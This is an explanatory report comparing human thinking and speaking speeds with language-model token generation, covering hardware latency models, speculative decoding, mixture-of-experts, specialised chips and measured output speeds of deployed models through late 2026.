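Many people think partly in words, so the speed of inner speech might be a better baseline than the speed of talking. Inner speech is hard to measure because only the thinker can hear it. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) had people time their own sentences. They produced full sentences faster silently than aloud, and the researchers attribute the difference to the time needed to move the mouth and tongue. An earlier experiment, in which people pressed a key at the start and end of each sentence, found no significant difference on average.

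Counting provides a check on these reports. *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech* found in three experiments that people who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in their heads. They counted further silently than aloud in only one of the three. Inner speech in full sentences therefore seems to run at about the speed of ordinary speech, or somewhat faster.

An experiment on condensed inner speech, in which a few words stand for a longer thought, gave a much higher figure, the equivalent of over 4,000 words a minute, or 89 tokens a second. People solved verbal problems silently, then reported the fragments of speech that had gone through their minds and expanded these into a full account of how they had solved each problem. The figure is the length of the full accounts divided by the time spent on the problems.

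The muscle activity correlated with the number of words in the fragments, which supports the idea that people had used them. But nobody had spoken the expanded accounts, even silently, and people may have added steps they worked out only while explaining. The figure shows how many words it can take to describe a few seconds of thought, not how fast words pass through the mind. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* cites an argument that researchers can neither manipulate nor measure how condensed inner speech is. If so, researchers have no reliable way to convert fragments into full sentences.

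### How the baseline changes the speed multiple

The agent in the opening example writes 100 tokens a second. Its speed multiple depends heavily on which human activity serves as the baseline.

| Human baseline | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Multiple for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished prose, 2,000 words in eight hours | 4.2 | 0.09 | 1,080 |
| Average typing | 51 | 1.1 | 88 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 2.7 | 38 |
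| Speech | 150 | 3.3 | 30 |
| Silent reading | 238 | 5.3 | 19 |
| Fastest confirmed reading | 800 | 18 | 5.6 |
| Condensed inner speech, expanded | 4,000 | 89 | 1.1 |

The same agent is a thousand times faster than a person or hardly faster at all, depending on which human activity it is compared with. The highest multiple is misleading because it compares a writer's finished words with everything the agent writes, including reasoning and discarded drafts. Human reading speed is also a poor match for the agent's writing speed, because reading is taking in text. A model can process many input tokens in a single forward pass, so its reading speed is separate from its writing speed.

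The closest human equivalent to reasoning tokens is inner speech in full sentences. If inner speech runs at 150 to 300 words a minute, the agent is 15 to 30 times faster. This range is reasonable for thinking that people do in words, but much of human thought may not be in words.

### Thought without words

Xie and Alanwar review evidence that people can still think after losing language. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can solve arithmetic and algebra problems and reason about what others believe. In healthy people, understanding computer code relies mainly on a brain network used for demanding tasks in general, and little or not at all on the language network. Counting a programmer's words could therefore miss much of the mental work.

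Healthy people also differ in how much inner speech they have. Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little of it with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but the two groups did equally well at switching between tasks. Someone with almost no inner speech would have a verbal thinking speed near zero, which is not how fast that person thinks.

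A model's text is an imperfect record of its processing too, because each forward pass does a great deal of computation that never appears as words. A model may also write far more than a person would need to. In the opening example, the agent writes 240,000 tokens, or about 180,000 words, to repair a program. An engineer who talked silently to themselves at 150 words a minute for the full eight-hour day would produce only 72,000 words. The agent writes 30 times as fast but uses 2.5 times as many words, so it would finish only 12 times as fast, not counting the time it spends waiting for tests to run.

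Comparing people and models by how fast they produce words exaggerates the speed multiple if it ignores people's wordless thought or the model's wordiness. It can also understate the multiple, because a person's inner speech can wander or repeat itself, and a skilled model may need fewer words for some problems. Timing how long a person and a model take to finish the same task avoids having to decide how much thinking each word represents.

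### Working hours

Some estimates of AI speed also account for software not needing rest. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an AI that runs continuously is available for 4.2 times as long. Compared with 30 hours of concentrated work, the factor is 5.6. Greenblatt and Lifland use a more cautious factor of three.

This factor of 5.6 can make a speed claim look much more dramatic. A model that produces 240 tokens a second writes 180 times as fast as a person who produces one word a second. Multiplying by 5.6 raises that to about 1,000 times as fast, although the model still takes just as long over each step.

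The benefit of longer hours also depends on the length of the job. If an AI and a person work at the same speed and both start at nine on Monday morning, they both finish an eight-hour job at five that afternoon. On a 40-hour job, the AI finishes at one on Wednesday morning and the person at five on Friday afternoon. The AI takes 40 hours of calendar time and the person takes 104, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio approaches 4.2 only on projects that last many weeks.

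## Hardware models: what limits a language model's serial speed

On today's AI chips, most of the time a language model takes to generate each token is spent moving data. The chips have to load the model's weights from memory into the circuits that multiply them, and chips that share a model have to exchange results at every layer. Engineers can estimate both delays from the chips' specifications and check the estimates against measurements.

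### What each token costs

The layers within each forward pass have to run in order, as the passes themselves do, because each layer works on the output of the one before. If a model has 80 layers and each layer needs four multiplications in sequence, the model performs 320 multiplications in a row for every token.

Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they occupy 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 can read its main memory at about 3.3 terabytes a second, so a single chip would take 42 milliseconds to read all the weights once. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 140 billion operations. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds, a three-hundredth of the reading time.

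*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same imbalance. A chip that generates one token at a time performs only one or two operations for each byte it reads, a small fraction of what it could do. Batching requests uses the spare capacity. An H100 can serve about 300 requests with one reading of the model's weights before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, but every user still waits the full 42 milliseconds for each token.

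Long documents and conversations give a model more to read, because it stores intermediate results for each earlier token and rereads them at every step. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, it has to read 36 gigabytes of stored results as well as 244 gigabytes of weights. This slows a single request only slightly, but each request in a batch has its own stored results. With more than about seven such requests, the chips spend longer reading stored results than weights. This slowdown matters for AI agents, which often build up long histories.

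### Erdil's model of token latency

Erdil's earlier estimate of 50 tokens a second, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, assumed 200 matrix multiplications in a row for each token, each large enough to keep a chip busy. A provider willing to leave some capacity idle can split each multiplication across several chips. If each multiplication takes the minimum time of 4.5 microseconds, the same calculation gives about 1,100 tokens a second. How close a real system can get depends on how quickly the chips can combine their results.

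Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* adds a step in which the chips combine their results. Each GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI models) holds one block of every weight matrix and multiplies it by part of the input, which yields only part of a sum. The GPUs have to add these parts together, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before the next multiplication can begin.

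In a simple arrangement, the GPUs form a ring and pass results from neighbour to neighbour. If there are R of them, the results make R − 1 hops while the GPUs add them up and another R − 1 while they share out the total. Erdil assumes that each hop takes one microsecond. Large groups of GPUs work best if the provider cuts each matrix into a grid, so that a sum involves only one row or column of it. R is then about the square root of the number of GPUs. This gives a simple formula:

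token latency = layers × reductions per layer × 2 × hop time × (√GPUs − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (GPUs × bandwidth)

The first part is communication time, and the second is the time to read the weights. Arithmetic does not appear because it happens during the reading and takes no longer than the reading, as long as the batch is not too large.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four reductions each, so a token requires 320 reductions. The communication time in milliseconds is 0.64 × (√GPUs − 1), and the reading time is 42.4 milliseconds divided by the number of GPUs.

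| H100s | Reading (ms) | Communication (ms) | Total (ms) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 234 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 102 |

The single-GPU case is hypothetical, since an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. The highest speed is 234 tokens a second, with 26 GPUs. A 27th would save 0.060 milliseconds of reading time and add 0.062 milliseconds of communication. After that, each extra GPU saves less reading time while the rings keep getting longer, and with 256 GPUs the model is slower than with eight.

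According to the formula, doubling the memory bandwidth raises the top speed of large models by about 26%, while halving the hop time raises it by about 59%. Erdil's full model includes more of the delays in real systems, such as the time needed to start each multiplication and each exchange. With one byte per weight, its limit for Llama 3 70B is 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 and 152 on the H100, two generations later. Newer chips have therefore increased serial speed much less than total computing power.

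### What happens as models grow

When the number of GPUs that minimizes latency is large, the minimum latency is roughly proportional to the two-thirds power of the number of layers times the cube root of the number of weights. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider. In the dense models Erdil considers (those that use all their weights for every token), the number of layers grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights. Latency therefore grows as the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large takes twice as long per token.

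Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. Their best latencies were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Given the smallest model's latency, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil warns against reading too much into this fit, because the simple model leaves out several effects that should slow large language models further, and its other omissions seem to cancel them out.

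The first human-level AI may be very large. A dense model with 7 trillion weights, a hundred times as many as Llama 3 70B, would generate about 23 tokens a second on H100s. That is still 3.5 to 7 times the likely speed of inner speech. At that rate, the agent in the opening example would take about 2.9 hours instead of 40 minutes to write the 240,000 tokens it uses to repair a program. With 20 minutes for tests, it would finish in a little over three hours, compared with the engineer's eight.

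By the same rule, the agent would be as slow as the engineer at about 50 trillion weights, and would write at the speed of ordinary speech at about 350 trillion. These figures extrapolate far beyond the largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion weights, and assume that a bigger model writes as many tokens as a smaller one. Still, they suggest that size alone is unlikely to make the first system slower than a person, unless it also needs far more reasoning tokens than current models.

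### Steinhardt's more optimistic estimate

An earlier analysis, *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022), reached a much higher speed. It estimates that a transformer, the standard type of language model, needs about 0.7 milliseconds for each pass on a cluster of A100 GPUs, which would be about 1,400 tokens a second. Steinhardt also argued that a provider could quadruple the speed each time it halved its utilisation, the share of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity in use.

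The argument relies on how arithmetic and data movement scale in matrix multiplication. Suppose the provider halves the height and width of each GPU's block of weights, and also halves the batch size. Each GPU then has an eighth of the arithmetic to do but a quarter of the data to move. Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the GPU finishes in a quarter of the original time, with its arithmetic circuits busy for only half of it. If nothing else took any time, the provider could repeat this and make the model as fast as it liked.

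However, the number of GPUs grows at each step, and they take longer to exchange results as a result. Steinhardt allowed about 1.5 microseconds of latency per multiplication. He acknowledged that latency would eventually become the limit, but left this out of the scaling rule. The 0.7-millisecond design needs between 512 and 2,048 GPUs. Erdil's full model replaces the ring with a faster branching arrangement between machines, and in it an exchange across 512 GPUs, with eight per machine, takes about 39 microseconds. The 160 exchanges in Steinhardt's example would then take 6.2 milliseconds, nearly nine times as long as the whole pass was supposed to take.

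Steinhardt's rule is reasonable as long as communication delays are small compared with the time everything else takes. Erdil's calculation suggests that on Nvidia's hardware, these delays become the main limit on speed well before a model reaches a thousand tokens a second.

### How long do the exchanges take?

Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia's research group reached a very different conclusion from Erdil's in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025). They calculated that Llama 3 70B could run at about 2,100 tokens a second for one user on 128 chips similar to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

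Almost the whole difference comes from the time assumed for each exchange between chips. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds for any group of more than 16 chips, with three exchanges per layer, for a total of 0.36 milliseconds per token. In Erdil's simple formula, each exchange between 128 chips takes about 21 microseconds, and the total is 6.6 milliseconds. Davies and colleagues based their figure on delays already demonstrated in other fast hardware and left out delays caused by software, so their result is best read as what a well-designed machine could reach.

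Measurements show that ordinary systems are much further from that limit. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) measured communication on a working cluster of 16 H20s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. A small exchange took about 33 microseconds whether the GPUs were in the same machine or in different ones, so Liu concluded that most of the delay came from software starting the exchange.

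Liu then calculated the speed limit for a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token. The limit is about 205 tokens a second, or 4.9 milliseconds per token. The 122 exchanges needed for each token take 4.0 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes only 0.6. Liu notes that adding GPUs would not raise the limit. Better software can cut each exchange to about 10 microseconds, which would raise the limit to nearly 480 tokens a second. This changes Erdil's account somewhat, because every exchange has a large fixed delay. Reducing the number of exchanges or the software delay may therefore help more than a better network layout.

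Software also slows models that run on a single chip. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four types of Nvidia GPU, with one request at a time. Running Qwen-2.5-7B, the slow and cheap L4 reached 81% of the speed its memory allowed. The H100, whose memory is 11 times as fast, reached only 27% of its own limit. According to Chen, this is because a processor has to launch hundreds of small programs on the GPU for each token, and launching them takes up a larger share of the time on a fast GPU.

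To test this, Chen recorded the whole sequence of programs once and replayed it, which avoids most of the separate launches. The time per token fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds on the H100 but barely improved on the L4. The result only partly supports the explanation. The H100 would take 3.9 milliseconds per token if memory speed were the only limit, so replaying the sequence closed less than a third of the gap.

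Depth makes the problem worse. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) examines models that send each token through the same layers several times. One of them, Ouro, has only 2.6 billion weights but runs 192 layers' worth of computation for each token. It produced 6.7 tokens a second, and the GPU was idle 65% of the time. Cutting the overhead raised the speed to 16.7 tokens a second, which is still slow for such a small model. If the first human-level AI reasons by looping through its layers, its serial speed could be much lower than you would expect from its size.

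Chip designers are working to reduce these delays. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) estimates that services with demanding speed targets can allow only 4 to 10 microseconds for each exchange, well below Liu's 33 but above the 1.5 that Davies and colleagues assume. A developer of the first human-level AI would probably have good software and recent hardware, so several hundred tokens a second is a more plausible limit for a large model than either 50 or 2,000. Davies and colleagues expect that exceeding 10,000 tokens a second will require smaller models, shorter contexts or ways of producing several tokens at once.

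### Drafting several tokens at once

A pass that checks several tokens takes little longer than a pass that writes one, because the GPUs read the weights only once either way. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the draft in one pass. The system keeps every token before the first rejected one, replaces the rejected token with one from the large model, and starts a new draft.

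The system compares the probabilities that the two models give to each drafted token. If the large model's probability is at least as high as the small model's, the system accepts the token. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does. The finished text has exactly the same statistical properties as text written by the large model alone, so no quality is lost.

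*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives the average number of tokens from each pass of the large model:

tokens per pass = (1 − α<sup>γ+1</sup>) ÷ (1 − α)

Here α is the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token, and γ is the number of tokens in the draft. With an 80% chance and four drafted tokens, each pass yields 3.36 tokens. Erdil's version has γ instead of γ + 1 in the exponent, which gives 2.95. His version leaves out the extra token the large model can add when it accepts the whole draft.

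*Beneath the Tokens* (2026) accounts for drafting time by dividing the result by 1 + γc, where c is the time for one pass of the small model as a fraction of the large model's. If the small model is ten times as fast, a four-token draft makes the system 2.4 times as fast. An eight-token draft yields 4.33 tokens per pass, but the extra drafting time keeps the speedup at 2.4. An 80% acceptance rate limits the speedup to fivefold, even with instant drafts of unlimited length.

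The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of acceptance, but the chance usually falls towards the end of a draft, according to *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026). Erdil found acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. In the full model, an 80% rate doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token, and makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster. The gain for a human-level AI would depend on how well a much weaker model could predict its text. Routine code and phrasing should be easy to draft, but the steps that require human-level ability may be the hardest.

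### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks and predicts all of them at once, rather than writing from left to right. It keeps the most probable tokens and predicts the rest again in the next pass. If it fills 256 blanks in 32 passes, it averages eight tokens per pass. Each pass takes more arithmetic than a pass that generates one token, but a GPU serving one user has plenty of spare capacity for that.

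The model chooses the tokens within a pass separately, so they may not fit together. If two blanks could be either "New York" or "Los Angeles", for example, the model could fill them with "New Angeles". It can avoid such errors by filling fewer blanks in each pass, but this gives up some of the speed.

Researchers have combined diffusion with speculative decoding to get around this. *Factorization-Error-Free Discrete Diffusion Language Model via Speculative Decoding* (2026) uses the same kind of acceptance test to remove the errors. *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* drafts text with a diffusion model and checks it with an ordinary model. Both approaches work best when nearby tokens are easy to predict together. A long argument in which each step depends on the last would still need many sequential passes.

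### Reading less for each token

Another way to save time is to read fewer weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3 can reach 215 tokens a second, compared with 122 for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, which uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token.

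The square-root rule gives 23 tokens a second for a model with 7 trillion weights that uses all of them for each token. If the model instead used the same share as DeepSeek-V3, or about 390 billion per token, and its speed depended only on those, it would produce about 100 tokens a second. This is a rough upper figure, since such a large model would also need more GPUs and more communication between them.

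The advantage shrinks when many users share the model, because different requests use different experts. Liu calculates that if a layer has 256 experts and each token uses eight, a batch of 64 requests needs about 87% of them. The GPUs then have to read most of the model on every pass. A developer that wanted one very fast copy would have to run it in small batches, which leaves much of the hardware idle.

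Developers can also store each weight with fewer bits. Erdil's simple formula predicts that halving the precision raises speed by 26%. In Erdil's full model, at settings that balance speed and cost, Llama 3 70B generates 83 tokens a second with 16-bit weights, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit.

However, the software has to support the smaller format. Chen tried three ways of running Qwen-2.5-7B with 4-bit weights on an L4. In theory, each should have cut the time per token from 62 milliseconds to about 16. The actual times were 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) reports that 8-bit weights raised peak throughput by 31% for a dense model and by 69% to 74% for two mixture-of-experts models. Those gains are across many requests, so they don't show how much faster a single copy would run.

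### Keeping the weights on the chip

Most AI chips store a model's weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. Memory on the processor itself is much faster but takes up a lot of space. Groq's chips use this on-processor memory and can read it at up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times the H100's rate, but each holds only about 230 megabytes. Llama 3 70B would fill about 600 of these chips at two bytes per weight.

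In Erdil's formula, speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so 24 times the bandwidth should make a model about 2.9 times as fast. Erdil found that Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the quickest one on Nvidia hardware, which is good evidence for the formula. It also shows why even a huge increase in memory bandwidth gives only a modest gain in speed unless communication improves too.

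Cerebras addresses both problems by making very large chips. Manufacturers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras keeps most of the wafer as one chip. Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, describes the chip as 57 times the size of an H100, with 900,000 processing cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. The cores exchange results across the silicon, which is much quicker than sending them between machines. Davies and colleagues assume that an exchange across a whole wafer could take as little as 0.8 microseconds.

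A large model still needs several wafers. Llama 3 70B would need four at two bytes per weight, and a model with 7 trillion weights would need about 160 even at one byte each. According to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), Cerebras places successive layers on successive wafers. Each token passes through the wafers in turn, so data has to leave a wafer only once every several layers. Cerebras runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way at up to 750 tokens a second, so the technique already works for a leading model. A developer could use it for the first human-level AI without designing a new chip, if it had access to enough wafers.

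### Building the weights into the circuits

The Canadian company Taalas makes chips whose circuits contain one particular model's weights, which removes the reading step almost entirely. The design resembles the one-multiplier-per-weight machine described earlier, but is practical to build. Taalas's first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B and produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, according to the manufacturer's figure in heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Erdil's simple limit for a model of that size on H100s is 966 tokens a second.

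Part of the gain comes from lower precision. Willison (2026) notes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the chip uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which may make the model less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B is also very small by current standards. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports the company's figure of 12,000 tokens a second for DeepSeek's R1 on 30 chips. R1 has 671 billion weights, so each chip would need to hold about 22 billion, nearly three times as many as the HC1. At that density, a model with 7 trillion weights would need more than 300 chips.

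Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware two months after receiving it. The first human-level AI might initially run at a few hundred tokens a second or less on general-purpose chips. If Taalas could turn that model into hardware as quickly, a version dozens of times faster could follow within the same year. However, the developer would have to leave the weights unchanged, and it may not want to spend heavily on fixed hardware for a model it expects to replace within months.

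## Observed speeds of deployed models

In late November 2026, the strongest AI models on sale generated between 35 and 123 tokens a second at standard speed. Ordinary speech runs at about 3.3 tokens a second, so these models wrote 11 to 37 times as fast as a person talks. OpenAI offers some customers 750 tokens a second, about 225 times the speed of speech. These multiples compare only the rate of producing words, and a model's advantage shrinks when it writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

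Even the slowest of these speeds is too fast for most people to follow. Ten tokens a second is 450 words a minute, nearly twice as fast as most people read. In *How fast is 10 tokens per second really?*, Willison (2026) recommends a simulator that displays text at 5 to 800 tokens a second.

### How testers measure speed

Many published speeds come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI services. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the company sends requests to each service every six hours and averages the results over five days. The prompts are about 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tokens long, and some tests are agent tasks with several rounds of work. The company prohibits providers from giving these requests special treatment and checks for it by sending identical requests from other accounts.

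Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* defined output speed as the number of tokens per second after that delay. Since 3 November, Artificial Analysis has instead divided the total number of tokens, including reasoning tokens, by the full duration of the request. If a model takes two seconds to start and then writes 1,000 tokens in ten seconds, its speed is 100 tokens a second by the old definition and about 83 by the new one.

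The change makes it hard to compare speeds from before and after November. The Korean edition of Artificial Analysis' page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists 71 tokens a second at the highest reasoning setting, apparently by the old definition, while a later page, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 45. Artificial Analysis changed its test prompts and its way of counting tokens at the same time, so the drop is not good evidence that the model slowed down.

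Other testers report different speeds. Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many AI providers, publishes median speeds from live traffic. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model at 82 to 83 tokens a second, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists it at 55 to 69. Two published speeds may therefore differ by up to 50% because of the measurement method rather than the model.

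Output speed leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for its tools, such as a program it is testing. It also describes a single request; Artificial Analysis measures the total throughput of a group of chips in a separate load test. Two models that both run at 50 tokens a second may write different numbers of words, because tokens differ in length and Artificial Analysis now relies on each provider's own count instead of counting every model's output with the same software.

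### Speeds of the strongest models

The largest version of Google's PaLM, a leading model of 2022, wrote at most a little over 30 tokens a second. Erdil noted that in 2023 GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5, a weaker model.

The table below gives later speeds for models that were at or near the top when they came out. Ranges cover a model's effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. The newest figures come from LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis data daily. Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) draws on the same data. Two news articles, *Gemini Takes the Lead* and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, give speeds for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.

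Two of the figures are calculated from comparisons with faster systems. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could run at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*, a collection of blog posts by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes a company as saying that its own model ran at 950 tokens a second, 13 times as fast as Sonnet 4.5.

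| Date | Model | Tokens a second | Multiple of speech | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 | 103 | 31 | LLMBase |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 73 | 22 | Willison |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 109 | 33 | *Gemini Takes the Lead* |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 64 | 19 | Dataconomy |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 16 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 16 | OpenAI |
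| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 | OpenAI |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55–69 | 17–21 | Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 45–49 | 14–15 | Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 67–77 | 20–23 | LLMBase |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 75–91 | 23–27 | LLMBase |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 35–53 | 11–16 | LLMBase |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 114–123 | 34–37 | LLMBase |

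The November 2026 figures probably all use the new definition. This may be one reason Fable 5.2 appears faster at higher effort settings, since a longer response spreads the initial delay over more tokens.

### Speeds of small and specialised models

Smaller models passed 1,000 tokens a second as early as 2024, usually on specialised hardware. Willison's posts record many of these speeds, some from companies' announcements and some from his own tests. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists Artificial Analysis results for 87 models, of which the diffusion model Mercury 2 is by far the fastest. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* covers one of Google's mid-range models. The fastest recent result for an ordinary small model is 3,431 tokens a second, which NVIDIA reports Artificial Analysis measured for Gemma 4 31B on NVIDIA's new Groq 3 LPX hardware.

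| Date | Model | Tokens a second | Multiple of speech | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3 8B on Groq | 1,050 | 315 | Willison |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Cerebras | 1,800 | 540 | Willison |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B on Cerebras | 2,000 | 600 | Willison |
| May 2025 | Gemini Diffusion | 857 | 257 | Willison |
| October 2025 | SWE-1.5 on Cerebras | up to 950 | 285 | Willison |
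| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras | 1,000, then 1,200 | 300–360 | Willison |
| February 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 17,000 | 5,100 | Willison |
| March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 506 | 152 | Artificial Analysis |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 204 | 61 | *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* |
| June 2026 | Mercury 2 (diffusion) | 1,075 | 323 | MEO Advisors |
| August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 1,029 | NVIDIA |
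| November 2026 | Muse Ember | 436–502 | 131–151 | LLMBase |

SWE-1.5 has hundreds of billions of weights and codes almost as well as the best models of its time, according to its developer. But it specialises in software, and a human-level AI would need a much wider range of skills.

### Have the strongest models become faster?

The strongest models have not become clearly faster since 2025. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for intelligence and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Claude Fable 5.2 is slower than GPT-5 was in 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra is about half as fast as GPT-5 was. Gemini 4 Neon is slightly faster than GPT-5 was.

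The new definition of output speed could be masking a modest improvement, but not a tenfold one. If it lowered every model's figure by as much as it lowered GPT-6 Astra's, Fable 5.2 would have reached about 140 tokens a second under the old definition.

Speeds can rise quickly when the model stays the same. Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens a second in August 2024 and at about 2,000 by the end of October. Speeds across the series have most likely stayed flat because developers have used better hardware and software to run more capable models for more customers, instead of generating each token faster. It is hard to check whether the more capable models are also larger, because companies such as OpenAI keep the sizes of their models secret.

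There is better evidence that providers run their models well below the speeds they could reach. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token and runs at 78 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. The hardware calculations gave limits of over 200 tokens a second for DeepSeek's previous generation, which used 37 billion weights for each token. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, first sold its trillion-weight Kimi K2 at 10 tokens a second, then added a version at 40 for a higher price. Customers can get GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54 tokens a second or at up to 750. Standard speed is therefore largely a commercial choice, and a developer could choose to run the first human-level AI faster.

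Trends in tokens per second do not show how much useful thinking each token represents. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model from Liquid AI, writes 427 tokens a second but scores only 6 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine difficult tests. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, writes 91 tokens a second and scores 65. Even if output speed stayed flat, useful thinking could have become much faster if each token now achieves more, or slower if models now write many more tokens to reach an answer.

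### Correcting for reasoning tokens

Suppose two models both write 50 tokens a second, 15 times the speed of speech, but one writes ten times as many tokens to reach the same answer. That model takes ten times as long, so its effective speed is only 1.5 times that of speech. At 750 tokens a second, the same difference reduces its advantage over speech from 225-fold to 22.5-fold.

Measured differences are often nearly this large. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) counted the tokens that models wrote while taking the same ten tests. Models without reasoning wrote about 14 million on average, and reasoning models about 77 million, or 5.5 times as many. A reasoning model running at 100 tokens a second would therefore take as long as a model without reasoning running at 18. This comparison does not adjust for quality, and the reasoning models generally gave better answers.

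Comparing a single model at different effort settings is more informative. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 13.1 million tokens at its lowest setting and 143.7 million at its highest, 11 times as many, while its score rose from 58 to 66. The model writes 55 tokens a second at the lowest setting and 69 at the highest, so the total writing time rises nearly ninefold. If a person needed as many words as the model uses at its lowest setting, speaking them would take 16.5 times as long as the model takes at that setting, but only 1.9 times as long as it takes at its highest.

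GPT-6 Astra writes at almost the same speed at every setting, but the time it takes varies enormously.

| Effort | Tokens a second | Tokens written, millions | Wait for the answer to begin, seconds | Minutes per task | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 10.3 | 3 | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 46 | 18.2 | 6 | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 48 | 25.6 | 37 | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 47 | 32.3 | 97 | 9.4 | 55 |
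| Maximum | 45 | 54.3 | 200 | 19.2 | 57 |

At the maximum setting, the model takes over three minutes to start answering a typical test request. At 45 tokens a second, it can write about 9,000 tokens in that time, which would take a person 45 minutes to say aloud.

The last increase in effort doubles the time per task but adds only two points. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found similar diminishing returns in 151 test runs on seven sets of problems. Its score divides the gain in accuracy by the increase in tokens. When GPT-5.5 moved from high to extra-high effort, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions rose by 0.3 percentage points, and the score implies that the model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. In some other cases, extra reasoning made the answers worse.

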